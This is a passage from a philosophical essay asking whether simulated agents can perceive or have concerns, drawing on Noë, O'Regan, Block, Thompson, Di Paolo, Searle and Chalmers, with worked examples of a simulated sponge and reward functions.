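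Block replies that Noë has mistaken what causes experience for what constitutes it. In an example from Noë's own summary of his book, a boxer's training makes his left hook effective, but the training isn't part of the punch, which would be just as effective however he had learned it. Block thinks that bodies, movements and surroundings likewise cause experience without being part of it. Thompson and Cosmelli report that he asks what belongs to the smallest set of conditions that would guarantee a given experience, and answers that nothing outside the brain does. On this view, the experience would occur even if the right brain state came about by accident.

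Thompson and Cosmelli reply on Noë's behalf that Block has misread what kind of claim Noë is making. In their view, Noë starts from what perceiving is, an interactive relation with the world, and then asks what mechanisms could support it. If perceiving is a relation between a creature and its surroundings, an explanation that mentions only the brain will be incomplete. They also argue that any vat able to keep a brain working normally would amount to a substitute body. *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?* contains a related reply, that Block's charge neglects the role of dynamical explanation, which explains a system by how its parts keep changing one another over time. If brain, body and surroundings continuously change one another, it may be hard to say where the causes of an experience stop and the experience starts.

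Noë's writings suggest another answer, which *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach. A Critical Account* (Dell'Anna and Paternoster, 2013) calls the argument from virtual experience. Part of what we experience, like the far side of the tomato, is "virtual" in the sense that it is present to us only as something we could reach, not in the sense of being computer-generated. No signal from the far side reaches the brain, so Noë infers that brain activity alone can't account for its presence.

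Clark objects with a dilemma. If only part of experience is virtual, the brain could still produce the rest. If all of it is virtual, we need a reason to believe something so surprising. Noë accepts the second option, that experience is virtual "all the way in", because even the simplest quality has hidden structure that we can't take in all at once. Clark finds this obscure, and replies that if Noë only means that experience unfolds over time, brain activity does too. Dell'Anna and Paternoster add that the brain is the most likely source of our sense of an object's hidden side, although they grant that Noë's account is somewhat plausible on this point.

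Someone looking from the front at a stage-prop tomato with no back could have the same sense of a far side as someone looking at a real tomato. This suggests that what the experience is like depends on the viewer's expectations, which could be entirely in the brain. But only the person looking at the real tomato has access to a far side. Noë and his defenders therefore have a good case that the environment is part of perceiving, but a weaker case that it is part of what perceiving feels like, which is Block's main interest.

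Deciding between Block and Noë would not settle whether simulated agents perceive. If Block is right, it doesn't matter that the agent's surroundings are artificial, since a physics engine can cause things just as physical surroundings can. Whether the agent perceives would then depend entirely on its internal states, and Block's view gives no reason to think that a trained policy could have the states that matter in a brain. If Noë is right, a policy connected to a simulated world is a better candidate for perceiving than the policy alone, provided that the simulated world counts as an environment.

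### Why a perceiver needs concerns

Noë published *Out of Our Heads* in 2009. When Smallwood interviewed him about the book in *Back Talk*, he distinguished two senses of "consciousness". In the narrow sense, it means having an experience, such as seeing or hearing something. In the broad sense, it means the whole life of the mind, including the hopes and desires that shape a person's life.

By 2021 Noë had also made these desires and needs part of his account of perception. He writes that what an animal cares about, knows and needs shapes its experience. A monkey and a person with very similar visual systems can look at the same book, but only the person sees a book, because books have a role in human life. The laws by which the image expands or tilts would be much the same for both, so those laws alone can't determine what a perceiver sees. A simulation that reproduced them perfectly would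 still leave something out.

In the same paper Noë warns against theories that omit the person or animal to whom the world is present. Many people make this mistake by concentrating on the brain, but he thinks, surprisingly for a sensorimotor theorist, that one can also make it by studying the interactions among brain, body and environment. The three functions that make up the simulated loop describe such interactions completely. If Noë is right, we could know all three and still not know whether the simulated bottle appeared to anyone.

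The requirement that a perceiver have concerns of its own is most explicit in Noë's 2024 Aeon essay *Rage against the machine*. Noë says that human beings are creatures of disturbance. In his image, we always have a pebble in the shoe, and the irritation makes us reorient ourselves and do things differently. He takes this idea from Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology who wrote that irritability is the germ of having a world. Without disturbance, Noë says, there is "no world, no care, and so, yes, no consciousness". He concludes that computers have no minds because they have no concerns of their own.

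A programmer can easily disturb a simulated humanoid by having the physics engine shove it at random moments, and a well-trained policy will recover its balance. In O'Regan's terms these shoves would be insubordinate, and in a more complex agent they might also be grabby. But Noë seems to mean that the disturbance must bother the creature, and an agent can correct for a shove without being bothered by it, as a thermostat corrects for an open window.

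Noë's main example is learning the piano. A piano has about 12,000 parts and a fixed way of working, and beginners have to adapt their hands, feet and posture to it. This is hard, and Noë thinks music comes from the difficulty. Good players push back against the instrument, for example by slapping it or finding sounds its design doesn't encourage. A player piano, which plays itself, does everything the mechanism requires without struggling. Noë says something similar about talking. We keep asking each other what we mean and objecting to each other's words, which changes the language. He calls this "entanglement" because we can't separate the skilled activity from its difficulty or from our criticism of how we do it.

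### Games with settled values

Noë traces the idea of thinking machines to two substitutions by the mathematician Alan Turing. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator and hidden players type messages instead of speaking, and Turing asked what would happen if a machine replaced one of the players. The typing was supposed to make the game harder by hiding the players' voices, but Noë argues that it put conversation into a form a machine could handle. A computing machine needs inputs and outputs that a finite alphabet can specify exactly. Text meets this condition, but speech, with its breath, movement and timing, does not. A simulated loop makes the same kind of substitution when it replaces reaching with a list of torques and looking with an array of numbers.

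Turing also put games in place of meaningful human exchange. Noë says that games, from the computational point of view, are "virtual worlds" with clear rules, unproblematic values such as points, and settled criteria for winning and losing. He thinks this describes only one side of real games, which also test their players. A child at a chess tournament, for example, may be anxious enough to be sick. Noë thinks this anxiety is part of what makes chess a human game, and that a machine that only makes good moves isn't playing in the full sense.

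Many simulated tasks fit his description closely. Suppose that engineers want the simulated arm to put a bottle on a shelf. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function and adjust the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The reward for each step might be

*r* = −*d* − *c*|*a*|²,

where *d* is the distance from the bottle to the shelf, |*a*|² measures the size of the motor command, and *c* sets how heavily the engineers penalise effort. Being close to the shelf is good and wasting effort is bad, and nothing that happens in the simulation can change this. The arm cannot come to think that the shelf is a silly place for a bottle.

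The reward is also less like a desire than it may seem, because the program doesn't have to compute it once training is over. The reward explains how the policy came to act as it does, just as training explains a boxer's punch, but it doesn't follow that the policy wants the bottle on the shelf.

But a goal can be an agent's own even if someone else chose it. Evolution and upbringing gave people most of their goals, and Noë agrees with the philosopher R. G. Collingwood that nobody is fully autonomous. His point must be that people can find their inherited values problematic and resist them. A programmer could try to meet this objection by letting an agent revise its reward in response to what happens to it. Noë could reply that the rule for revising the reward is still fixed, but he would then need a reason to think that the way brains work doesn't fix human revision in the same way. The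 objection about settled values counts strongly against a simple simulated task, but it is hard to see how it could count against every possible program.

Commenters on the Leiter Reports post *Computers plainly can't think* raised a similar objection. Siddharth Muthukrishnan took Noë to claim that something thinks only if its actions are bound up with reflection on whether and how to perform them. This seems too strong. Someone absorbed in a well-defined mathematical problem, or driving home without questioning the rules of the road, is surely thinking or doing something. If being able to reflect is enough, language models seem to qualify too, since they can notice that a problem is badly worded and ask what it means. Another commenter asked about shellfish, which presumably have some sort of cognition but don't criticise what they do.

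A defender of Noë answered that the essay is about struggle, and that struggle comes from desire. On this reading, a machine can no more want to win at chess than it can want to eat, because it doesn't eat and its existence doesn't depend on eating. This fits perception better than the reading about reflection, since a hungry shellfish has needs even if it never reflects. It also fits the 2021 paper, in which Noë attributes practical knowledge to animals without language. But the defender's critics replied that he had not said why a machine couldn't have needs of the relevant kind. Answering them requires explaining where needs come from.

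### Life, survival and habit

The philosopher Evan Thompson, who helped found the enactive approach, offers an answer based on living things. On this approach, living beings are autonomous and make sense of their surroundings in terms of their own activity. *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (Thompson, 2012) accepts much of the sensorimotor theory but argues that the 2001 version lacks the subject it needs, someone who has the practical knowledge that the theory uses to explain perception.

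Thompson says that a system must be autonomous to be such a subject. Its processes must depend on one another for their existence, and together they must make the system a unity. His standard example is a living cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together. Some bacteria tumble until they face towards more sugar, and then swim that way. This sensorimotor loop helps the cell maintain itself. Sucrose is food only when there is an organism that can live on it.

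O'Regan and Noë's missile has a similar loop, but Thompson denies that it has any mastery. It doesn't produce or maintain itself, so he thinks an observer reads the "knowledge" of tracking into it. O'Regan and Noë had said that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's purpose, and the missile's purpose, which it destroys itself to achieve, belongs to the people who built it. By Thompson's standard, a policy that moves simulated bottles would have no mastery either, however skilled it looked.

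Thompson also points out a limit to what sensorimotor laws can explain. In 2003, Hurley and Noë tried to explain why an experience is like seeing rather than hearing. They admitted that this doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, so they took a conscious subject for granted. O'Regan, Noë and Erik Myin went further, claiming that the sensorimotor approach can explain that too. On Hurley and Noë's version, if we found the laws of vision in a simulated loop, we could learn what the agent's experience was like if it had any, but not whether it had any. Thompson doesn't think autonomy completes the explanation either. When you pick up a bottle, the feeling of gripping it is immediately yours, without your having to identify it as yours, and he thinks a theory must account for this as well.

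Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, argued in 2005 that things don't matter to a system just because it produces itself. A system that merely keeps itself going either exists or doesn't, so we can't yet say that it is doing better or worse. He therefore added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate its state in relation to the limits within which it can survive. An adaptive organism drifting towards one of those limits acts to turn back before reaching it. When engineers discard a policy during training because it earns too little reward, the policy hasn't shown adaptivity, because it didn't detect that it was in danger or do anything to avoid it.

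Metabolism may not be the only source of concerns. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran propose that habits can ground their own kind of agency. A habit in their sense sustains itself, because acting on it strengthens the conditions for acting on it again, and it fades if the agent stops. Habits also support and conflict with one another, forming a network, and an agent that regulates its activity to preserve this network has something at stake besides staying alive. This would explain why a pianist might dread losing the ability to play, or why people keep up habits that damage their health.

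Noë also describes perceiving as habitual activity, though for a different reason. He wants to treat perception neither as a deliberate act nor as something that merely happens in the brain, and habits belong to us even when we aren't deliberately controlling them. He used to resist Thompson's claim that living beings bring forth their worlds, saying that we make experience and not the world, but in 2021 he wrote that their positions were not so different after all. However, he doesn't commit himself there to Thompson's definition of autonomy, and one can accept that perceivers need concerns without accepting that all concerns come from life.

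Others do tie the mind closely to life. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's prize-winning essay as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. If the title is right, no current machine is conscious, and a simulated agent could be conscious only if something in a simulation could be alive.

### A simulated metabolism and a simulated habit

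Suppose a programmer simulates one of Thompson's bacteria. Simulated enzymes break down simulated sucrose, the energy maintains a simulated membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. If the cell finds no sucrose, the membrane dissolves. The simulated cell might therefore need sugar, or the program might only represent a cell that needs it.

Simulating something sometimes produces a real instance of it. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, because adding only requires getting from numbers to their sum in the right way, but a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Thompson's definition of autonomy, taken from the biologist Francisco Varela, might seem to imply that a simulation can really produce autonomy, as it can adding. The definition concerns how processes depend on one another, and it requires them to form a unity "in whatever domain they exist". A cell's components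 exist in the chemical domain, but the wording doesn't restrict autonomy to chemistry. A simulated cell might therefore be autonomous in a computational domain even if it weren't alive.

One objection is that the simulated parts don't really sustain one another. The computer keeps the membrane in memory and would use about as much electricity if the cell were starving. Someone could also save the cell's state and restart it after it had died. But these facts are less decisive than they look, because the laws of physics also carry on when a real bacterium dies, and bacteria would still need food even if we could copy them atom by atom. A defender of the simulated cell can say that the program's rules play the same role for it as the laws of physics do for us.

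A better objection to calling the process metabolism is that metabolising means taking in matter and energy and using them to maintain oneself, and simulated sucrose supplies neither. When Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a self-maintaining cell on a grid in 1974, they called the result a model. If concerns require metabolism in this literal sense, then nothing in a simulation has concerns, however it is programmed.

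Habits are more like adding. A simulated walker could have a controller that keeps changing while the program runs, so that walking with a certain gait strengthens the connections that produce it, and walking differently weakens them. The simulated legs don't carry any real weight, but the gait is a real pattern in what the program does, and it will disappear if the walker stops using it. If a habit is just a self-sustaining pattern of sensing and moving, the walker has one. Many trained policies don't, because engineers fix their connections at the end of training, and nothing the policies do afterwards makes their behaviour more or less likely to survive.

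It is less clear that such a habit would give the walker a concern. A flame also sustains itself, by heating the fuel around it, but it doesn't care whether it goes out. Di Paolo and his colleagues can answer that an agent must actively regulate a whole network of self-sustaining patterns. A simulated agent could in principle do this too. Anyone who still denies that it cares about anything must either add a condition, such as life, or explain why regulating a network of habits amounts to caring in us but not in the simulation.

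### Whether concerns rule out simulations or only present machines

Noë means his conclusion to cover all computers. He ends the Aeon essay by saying of our making of meaning that "no computer can do this", and he rejects the idea that machines might later open their eyes on a world of their own. However, several of his reasons are about what computers are like now and how we use them. We build them to play our games, they don't invent new ones, and we train language models on large data sets. An agent that lived in a simulation for a long time, revised its aims and found some of its circumstances intolerable would differ from these machines in those respects. His claim that computing needs exactly specified inputs and outputs would still apply to that agent. But he uses this claim to show that text is a poor substitute for speech, and he doesn't show that a system with exactly specified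 inputs can't have concerns.

Noë elsewhere describes intelligence in a way that allows for intermediate cases. Man Without Qualities' *AI as applied philosophy* quotes a short piece in which he asks whether an ant is smart and says that no experiment could settle it. He holds that intelligence, if it is anything, is "an appropriate and autonomous responsiveness to the world around us", which is a matter of both degree and interpretation. If concerns also come in degrees, some future machine would probably be a borderline case. Noë also holds that thoughtless creatures couldn't see, so he agrees with O'Regan that perceiving takes some sort of thought. A program might meet this condition to some extent too.

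The claim that concerns come from metabolism is what excludes simulated agents as such. It is about the agent's needs and doesn't require the agent's surroundings to be physical. A person wearing a virtual reality headset is alive and can care a great deal about what happens in a game. One can also imagine a program that has to do well in a simulated world to pay for its electricity, and that stops running for good if it fails. Its existence would really depend on what it did, and if it regulated its behaviour to stay within its budget, it would come close to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity. But it would need electricity, which is physical, and the simulated food would matter to it only as a means of getting electricity.

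## Whether a simulated sponge is soft

O'Regan thinks a soft sponge could never feel hard, because what we mean by feeling softness requires the sponge to react in the right way when we press it, and "this can only occur if objectively the sponge is soft". He therefore finds it inconceivable that people could have the swapped sensations philosophers sometimes imagine, in which soft things feel to them the way hard things feel to everyone else.

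If a simulated sponge can't be objectively soft, then by this standard an agent that presses it can't feel softness, even if the agent meets all of O'Regan's other conditions. He doesn't discuss simulated sponges, so any verdict on them must be inferred from what he says about ordinary ones. Softness is at least a fair test, because he picks it as a case where his approach works well, while admitting that colour and smell don't seem to involve acting on the world.

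### The same press in two loops

O'Regan gives no measurements for his sponge, so the example below supplies its own, along with an ideal engine that follows its formula exactly. Suppose the sponge pushes back in proportion to how far a finger has pressed into it:

*F* = *kx*

Here *F* is the force in newtons, *x* is the depth in metres, and *k* is the stiffness in newtons per metre. If the sponge's *k* is 100, a robot finger that presses with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple, sinks in until the sponge pushes back equally hard. The depth is then *x* = 2/100 = 0.02 metres, or 2 centimetres. For a china plate *k* might be 100,000, and the same press would sink in a fiftieth of a millimetre. In this model, *k* determines where an object falls on O'Regan's scale from things that give way to things that don't.

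On a physical robot, the policy sends a command to press with 2 newtons, a motor drives the finger, the foam bends, and a sensor in the joint measures a depth of 2 centimetres. In the simulation, the same command goes to the engine. The engine divides 2 by 100, the number stored for the sponge, moves the simulated finger in by the result, and returns that depth as a reading.

| Force commanded | Foam sponge | Simulated sponge | China plate |
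|---|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | 1 cm | 1 cm | 0.01 mm |
| 2 newtons | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0.02 mm |
| 3.7 newtons | 3.7 cm | 3.7 cm | 0.037 mm |

The agent may never press with 3.7 newtons, but in both loops the reading would be 3.7 centimetres if it did. If *a* is the commanded force and *o′* is the resulting reading, then *o′* = *a*/*k* in both loops, for every force the finger can apply.

It follows that no policy can treat the two sponges differently. Suppose the same policy starts in both loops with the same memory and first input, and with the same random numbers if it makes random choices. It sends the same command to both sponges and gets the same reading back, so it chooses its second command from the same memory and input, and so on for as long as the loops run. Real foam departs from the formula by stiffening as a hand squashes it, and real engines depart from it too, but people could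 still disagree about the simulated sponge even if both followed the formula exactly.

### Why the law seems to hold

O'Regan defines sensorimotor laws as "objective laws linking actions to resulting sensory changes". The simulated loop has such a link, and the definition doesn't specify what the link is made of. He also says that softness can't be found anywhere in particular because it is an abstraction. In 2005, O'Regan and colleagues had similarly denied that we feel softness through softness detectors in the fingertips. If softness is a pattern in what happens when one presses, the lack of anything squashy inside the computer doesn't count against the simulated sponge's being soft.

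The idea that an agent's surroundings link its commands to its input is older than the sensorimotor theory. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby asked his readers whether they agreed that an organism's muscles are its environment's input and its sense organs the environment's output. On that view, the sponge's input is a force and its output is a depth. *The Black Box*, a summary of one of Ashby's chapters, describes three systems that he thought behaved identically: a heavy wheel that turns against a spring, an electrical circuit, and a differential equation. Someone who could only set the input and watch the output couldn't tell which system they had.

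This doesn't show that softness is interchangeable in the same way. *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes* lists the irrelevance of a system's material as a peculiarity of cybernetics. Ashby chose to study ways of behaving, which meant ignoring what a system is made of. But the dispute here is about whether a sponge is still soft once we ignore its material.

A running engine differs from a description because its output depends on how hard the agent presses. This is a reply to a sceptic who says that the computer only describes a law that holds of real sponges. A physics textbook contains the formula *F* = *kx*, but nothing in the book changes when someone presses on the page. A recording is closer to the engine. Suppose the physical robot pressed with 1 newton and then with 2, and its saved readings were played back to an agent that happened to send the same commands. Both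 readings would be right. But if the agent had pressed with 2 newtons first, it would still have received 1 centimetre, the reading for 1 newton.

David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (1993) makes this difference central to its account of what it takes to run a program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any physical system runs every program of a certain simple kind, because we can pair the states the system goes through between 12:00 and 12:10 with the states the program would go through. Chalmers replies that the system must also match the program in what it would do in other circumstances. If the program has state A lead to state B, the system must be such that it would go to B if it were in A. The same must be true of every transition in the program, including those that never occur.

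A computer running the physics engine meets this condition, but the recording doesn't. The link between 3.7 newtons and 3.7 centimetres is therefore a fact about how the computer would behave, just as the corresponding link for the foam is a fact about how the foam would behave. This standard is generous enough that a table listing the right depth for every force would also meet it, so anyone who thinks the engine makes the law hold should think the table does too.

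O'Regan and Noë's straight line supports this case too, though less than it may seem to. The reason why moving along the line leaves the stimulation unchanged is geometrical. The line consists of the points

*p* + *t***d**,

where *p* is a point on it, **d** is its direction and *t* is any number. When the eye moves along the line by *c***d**, the points' positions relative to the eye become *p* + (*t* − *c*)**d**. As *t* runs through all the numbers, so does *t* − *c*, which means that this is the same set of points. Whatever code turns the line into signals, it has the same thing to work on before and after the movement. An ideal simulated line, with a stored *p* and **d**, satisfies the proof as well as any line in the physical world.

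But the scrambled optic nerve and the corrugated retina that O'Regan and Noë imagine only change what lies between the line and the brain, and there is still a line in front of the eye. The example shows that a law can still hold when signals carry it differently, but leaves open whether it holds when we replace the thing sensed. This further step is easy for straightness, which depends only on where the points are. It is harder for softness, because foam's giving way by *F*/*k* is a fact about foam that geometry does not guarantee.

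### If someone switched the cable

Suppose we extend O'Regan and Noë's story about the underwater vessel past the point where the engineers have made sense of their scrambled control panel. One night, someone on the ship unplugs the cable from the vessel and plugs it into a simulator, which computes the currents, the wreck, the cameras and the robot arms. In the morning, the lever that tilted the vessel still tilts the picture on the engineers' screen, and when a robot arm presses into a rotten mattress, the dials move as they did the day before. The engineers notice no change, and everything they have learned about the panel still works.

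The engineers have still lost knowledge about the Titanic. If they write in the log that the mattress is still in one piece, they no longer have good grounds for saying so, and the entry will be false if the mattress fell apart in the night. Chalmers thinks that most mental properties depend only on the pattern of causes inside a system, but he makes an exception for knowledge. If we move someone who knows a fact to surroundings where it isn't a fact, they no longer know it. The engineers haven't lost the laws that connect the levers to the dials, because those laws still hold.

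An agent that has only ever lived in a simulation is more like an engineer who joined the team after the switch and was never told about the Titanic. This engineer had no knowledge of the wreck to lose, and the levers work as the engineer has learned to expect.

The story is less helpful about softness. The engineers only watch screens and dials, so they never feel the mattress, even before the switch. Someone who thinks only physical things are soft can say that the dials measured how soft something was until the switch, and no longer measure anything.

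### Nothing gives way

In the computer, no surface moves by 2 centimetres, no foam bends and springs back, and the stiffness is a number in memory. Anyone can check the real foam's 2 centimetres with a ruler, but the simulated sponge's 0.02 is a length in metres only because the programmer decided that it is, and the program would run the same way if the manual gave the unit as yards.

In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter based on his 1984 Reith Lectures, the philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a thing doesn't produce it. Programmers can simulate the flow of money in the British economy, the distribution of power in the Labour Party, or a warehouse fire in east London, but nobody mistakes the result for the real thing or expects that "a computer simulation of a storm will leave us all wet". Harnad (2012) makes a similar point in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a commentary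 on Chalmers's paper. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but the simulation can't heat a real house, only a simulated one.

Searle and Harnad were writing about minds. Searle wanted to refute the claim that running the right program is enough for thinking, and he extends his argument to programs that control physical robots. He imagines sitting inside a robot's skull and shuffling symbols, without knowing that some of them come from its cameras. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives a symbol but has no idea what it means. Someone who accepts this argument will deny that a computer-controlled robot understands anything, whether the sponge it handles is physical or simulated. But one can accept what Searle says about storms without accepting his view of minds, and apply it to the sponge instead of the agent.

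This objection fails where it relies on the stiffness being only a stored number. Suppose a steel plate is mounted on a motor, and a small computer measures how hard a finger is pushing in newtons, divides the force by a stored 100, and has the motor draw the plate back by that many metres. A push of 2 newtons would move the plate by 2 centimetres, and someone with their eyes shut would find that it gave way like the sponge. O'Regan would have good reason to say that they felt softness. Searle holds that the numerals in a computer mean nothing by themselves, but nobody has to interpret the 100 for the plate to draw back. The plate still differs from the simulated sponge in that it physically moves.

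### Whether softness is like wetness

Someone who thinks a simulated sponge can be soft might reply that wetness is a bad comparison. Being wet means having water or some other liquid on you, so something that contains no liquid can't make you wet. But softness doesn't require any particular material. Foam, feathers, butter and airbeds are all soft because they give way when someone presses them. If softness is just this relation between pressing and giving way, then perhaps a simulated sponge can really be soft, as a simulated calculator can really add.

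Searle's own examples show that this argument is incomplete. Power in the Labour Party is a relation between people, and simulating it doesn't give anyone power, because the simulation contains no people. A relation can't hold unless the things it relates exist, so whether softness can exist in a simulation depends on which things softness relates.

Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts, such as replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Flying isn't an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern of causes inside it as one in the air. Digestion isn't one either. If we gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same way, it would eventually stop breaking down food.

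Softness survives more of these changes than digestion does. If we replace the foam with springs, and then the springs with the plate and its motor, the object still gives way when pressed. If we then replace the plate and the finger with circuits that exchange signals standing for force and depth, the pattern of causes stays the same, but nothing moves under a push. The kind of softness foam has depends on movement through space, much as flying depends on height. Chalmers devised the test to defend the idea that the right program is enough for a mind, but it suggests that the simulated sponge isn't soft.

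The sensorimotor law, however, passes the test. It relates the agent's commands to its input, and neither of these is missing from the simulation as the party members are. The policy issues a command, which is a physical event in the computer, and receives a reading that depends on it. After we replace the foam with circuits, *o′* = *a*/*k* is still true. A simulated loop can therefore make the law of softness hold without containing anything soft. By analogy with Harnad's furnace, the simulated sponge gives way only to a simulated finger, but that is the only finger the agent has. (Chalmers has since argued that virtual objects are real digital objects, which would give the finger something real to press, though still nothing that moves in physical space.)

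### What "objectively soft" requires

Whether the simulated agent could feel softness depends on whether O'Regan requires an object that is actually soft, or only the sensorimotor law of softness. The two normally occur together, so he has had little reason to separate them, and his wording supports both readings. He says that softness is a sensorimotor law, which suggests that the law is enough, but he also says that softness feels as it does because of "the objective physical facts that describe the interaction we have with the sponge", which suggests that a real sponge is needed.

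The 2001 article is no clearer. O'Regan and Noë say that sight and touch may sample "the same objective properties" under different laws, which suggests that an object's shape doesn't depend on either set of laws. But they also quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that locating an object means representing to oneself the muscular sensations that go with the movements needed to reach it. He says that these sensations don't presuppose that space exists.

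In another invented case, someone's hand rests on a hard plate, and a device intercepts the nerves that run to and from the hand. When the person tries to press, the device keeps the hand still and sends back the signals that a sponge would have caused, for every force and every way of pressing. The law of softness then holds between the person's commands and their input, although the plate is hard. O'Regan and colleagues wrote in 2005 that it seems impossible to imagine going through the exploratory pattern of softness while experiencing hardness. If this person is going through that pattern, they feel softness. Taken literally, O'Regan's remark that the sponge must be objectively soft implies that they don't.

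O'Regan accepted that Block's brain in a vat could experience red, so it would be odd for him to deny that the person feels softness on the grounds that the hand never moves and so isn't exploring anything. But he required that brain to have encoded a past that included red things, so he could say that a person must have known real sponges before an illusion of one could feel soft. A wholly simulated agent would fail this condition, though he doesn't state it as a general rule.

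His statements fit together best if "objective" means "not just in the perceiver's mind". An objective law then holds whatever the agent believes, and other people can check it. The simulated sponge meets this standard because an agent that expects it to be hard still gets a reading of 2 centimetres for 2 newtons, and an engineer can confirm the law by sending their own commands. The phrase "objective physical facts" need not exclude the simulation either, if it can cover facts about whatever physical thing connects the commands to the input, which here is a computer.

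The simulated sponge doesn't count as soft if the relevant facts have to concern pressure on a surface that moves. It also doesn't count as soft if an objective law has to reveal a property that the object has whether or not anyone presses it, and that property is softness as foam has it. The simulated sponge does have something like such a property, because its *k* is 100 even when no one is pressing it, but that alone doesn't make it soft in the way foam is.

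O'Regan's purpose in the passage favours the more lenient interpretation. He wants to show that softness couldn't feel like hardness, and for this he only needs the input to change with pressing as it does for soft things, not as it does for hard ones. This is as true of the simulated sponge as of the foam, since no swap of sensations would turn a reading of 2 centimetres into a fiftieth of a millimetre. But his examples of softness all involve things that physically give way, and a reader can fairly take his words about physical facts literally. If he meant them that way, a better physics engine wouldn't make the simulated sponge soft, because the engine in the example already follows *F* = *kx* perfectly.

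## Whether the simulated world is outside the agent

The simulated sponge keeps its stiffness of 100 while nothing is pressing it, so an agent that has forgotten how far it gives way can find out by pressing it again. O'Regan and Noë think perceivers use their surroundings this way all the time, as an "outside memory", an idea O'Regan put forward in 1992. Simulated surroundings can serve as outside memory only if they are in some sense outside the agent, and it isn't obvious what that means when one computer runs both.

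### Looking again instead of storing a picture

O'Regan and Noë compare seeing with ordinary remembering. Someone in an office knows a lot about their home. While they think about the kitchen, the bedroom isn't on their mind, but they can bring it to mind whenever they like. Similarly, a flick of the eye or of attention makes any detail of a scene available. The brain doesn't need a detailed copy of the scene, because the perceiver can go back to the scene itself.

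O'Regan and Noë explain our impression of seeing everything in front of us at once by comparing it to a refrigerator light. The light is on whenever we open the door to check, so it seems to be on all the time. Likewise, whenever we check whether we are seeing some part of a scene, we attend to that part and therefore see it. Sudden changes also attract our attention, which makes us feel that we are keeping track of the whole scene. Nothing similar alerts us to changes in ordinary memory, so we can forget a Latin noun overnight without noticing.

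The idea led O'Regan to predict change blindness. If people don't store a detailed picture, they should miss large changes whenever something, such as a flicker of the whole image, hides the flash of movement that normally attracts attention. Experiments confirmed this. Some commentators objected that other theories could also explain the result. For example, people might store a detailed picture that each flicker destroys. O'Regan and Noë accept that change blindness doesn't prove their theory, but they think this alternative fits badly with other experiments.

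They also describe pilots who practised landings in a simulator with flight data displayed in their line of sight. Some didn't notice an obstruction on the runway, and one said he wouldn't have believed it if he hadn't later watched the recording. The obstruction was visible, but the simulated scene was useful as an outside memory only to pilots who consulted it.

O'Regan and Noë accept that the visual system keeps some information from one eye movement to the next. In the notation of the simulated loop, the agent's memory *m* can be small because the state of the scene, *s*, contains the rest.

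### Three ways of being outside

A simulated world doesn't seem to need separate hardware to be outside the agent. Suppose the policy runs on one computer and the physics engine on another, and an engineer moves the engine onto the policy's computer. The agent gets the same readings for the same commands as before. Even if the move meant that the world was no longer outside the agent, nothing the agent could sense or do would change. Separate hardware isn't enough either, since engineers can split a large policy across several processors without turning one half into the other half's surroundings.

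O'Regan and Noë want the world to be outside the head so that it can hold the detail the perceiver doesn't store. A physics engine can do this whichever machine it runs on. Someone could still object that a simulated bottle is "in the head" of the computer, but Noë's own view that the mind needn't stop at the skull makes it hard to treat physical location as decisive.

A better criterion is that the world has its own state, which the agent can learn about only through its senses. Erasing *m* should not change *s*. If we change the label on the simulated bottle while the camera points elsewhere, the agent should not be able to tell until it looks back. Some simulated tasks fail this criterion because the programmer gives the policy the exact position of every object at every step. Such an agent never has to look for anything, so it has little use for an outside memory.

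The world should also be independent of the agent's control, meaning that the agent can change it only by acting and that the result can differ from what the agent expected or wanted. A notebook meets this condition, since it is still outside the person who writes in it. One sign of independence is insubordinateness, O'Regan's term for input that changes without the perceiver's doing. A motionless room is independent too, because a locked door stays locked even if the agent was sure it was open.

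To be outside the agent, a simulated world must have its own separate state as well as being independent of the agent. A person may be unable to stop an obsessive thought, but the thought isn't part of their surroundings. By these two criteria, a game running on a tiny computer implanted in someone's skull would be outside that person if they could explore it only by sending it commands and receiving images. This is odd but seems acceptable, because the person could look again and discover that they had misremembered what they saw.

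### Dreams as the test case

Dreams seem to present a world when the dreamer isn't interacting with one. O'Regan and Noë list them with new glasses and fish tanks as cases where the usual sensorimotor laws fail. They say that blinking has no effect in a dream, and that in such cases we have the impression that something unusual is happening. That is true of new glasses, but most dreamers notice nothing strange until they wake up.

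O'Regan and Noë also say that dreamt details are unstable. The dream researcher Stephen LaBerge told them that the writing on a card in a dream is different every time the dreamer looks at it. They suggest that without the world to serve as its own model, the visual system can't keep an experienced world steady.

Several commentators thought that dreams refuted the theory. Revonsuo (2002), for example, pointed out in *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature* that the sleeping brain regularly generates vivid visual experiences, almost always organised as being in a world. O'Regan and Noë replied, as they did about paralysed people, that experience requires knowledge of the sensorimotor laws, which dreamers have, but does not require movement. They accepted that brain activity during dreaming is enough to produce the dreamer's experiences, but doubted Revonsuo's claim that dreams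 have the same form as waking experience. They predicted systematic differences, because a dreamer who goes back to inspect something is only dreaming of inspecting it.

O'Regan and Noë accept that brain activity is enough for dreams, so they allow for experience without an outside world. A simulated agent whose surroundings failed all three criteria might therefore still have something like a dream if it had the right kind of mastery, but it wouldn't be perceiving anything.

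Noë continued to appeal to instability to answer the objection from dreams. According to Barkasi's *What should the sensorimotor enactivist say about dreams?* (2021), Noë holds that dreams fail to replicate perceptual experience because they lack its detail and stability. His opponents reply that some dreams are detailed and stable, and that brain activity could explain why others aren't. This is a strong reply if Noë means that every dream is unstable. But stability is only a sign of having a world to look at. Someone with an excellent memory might dream the same words on a card twice even though there was no card to look at.

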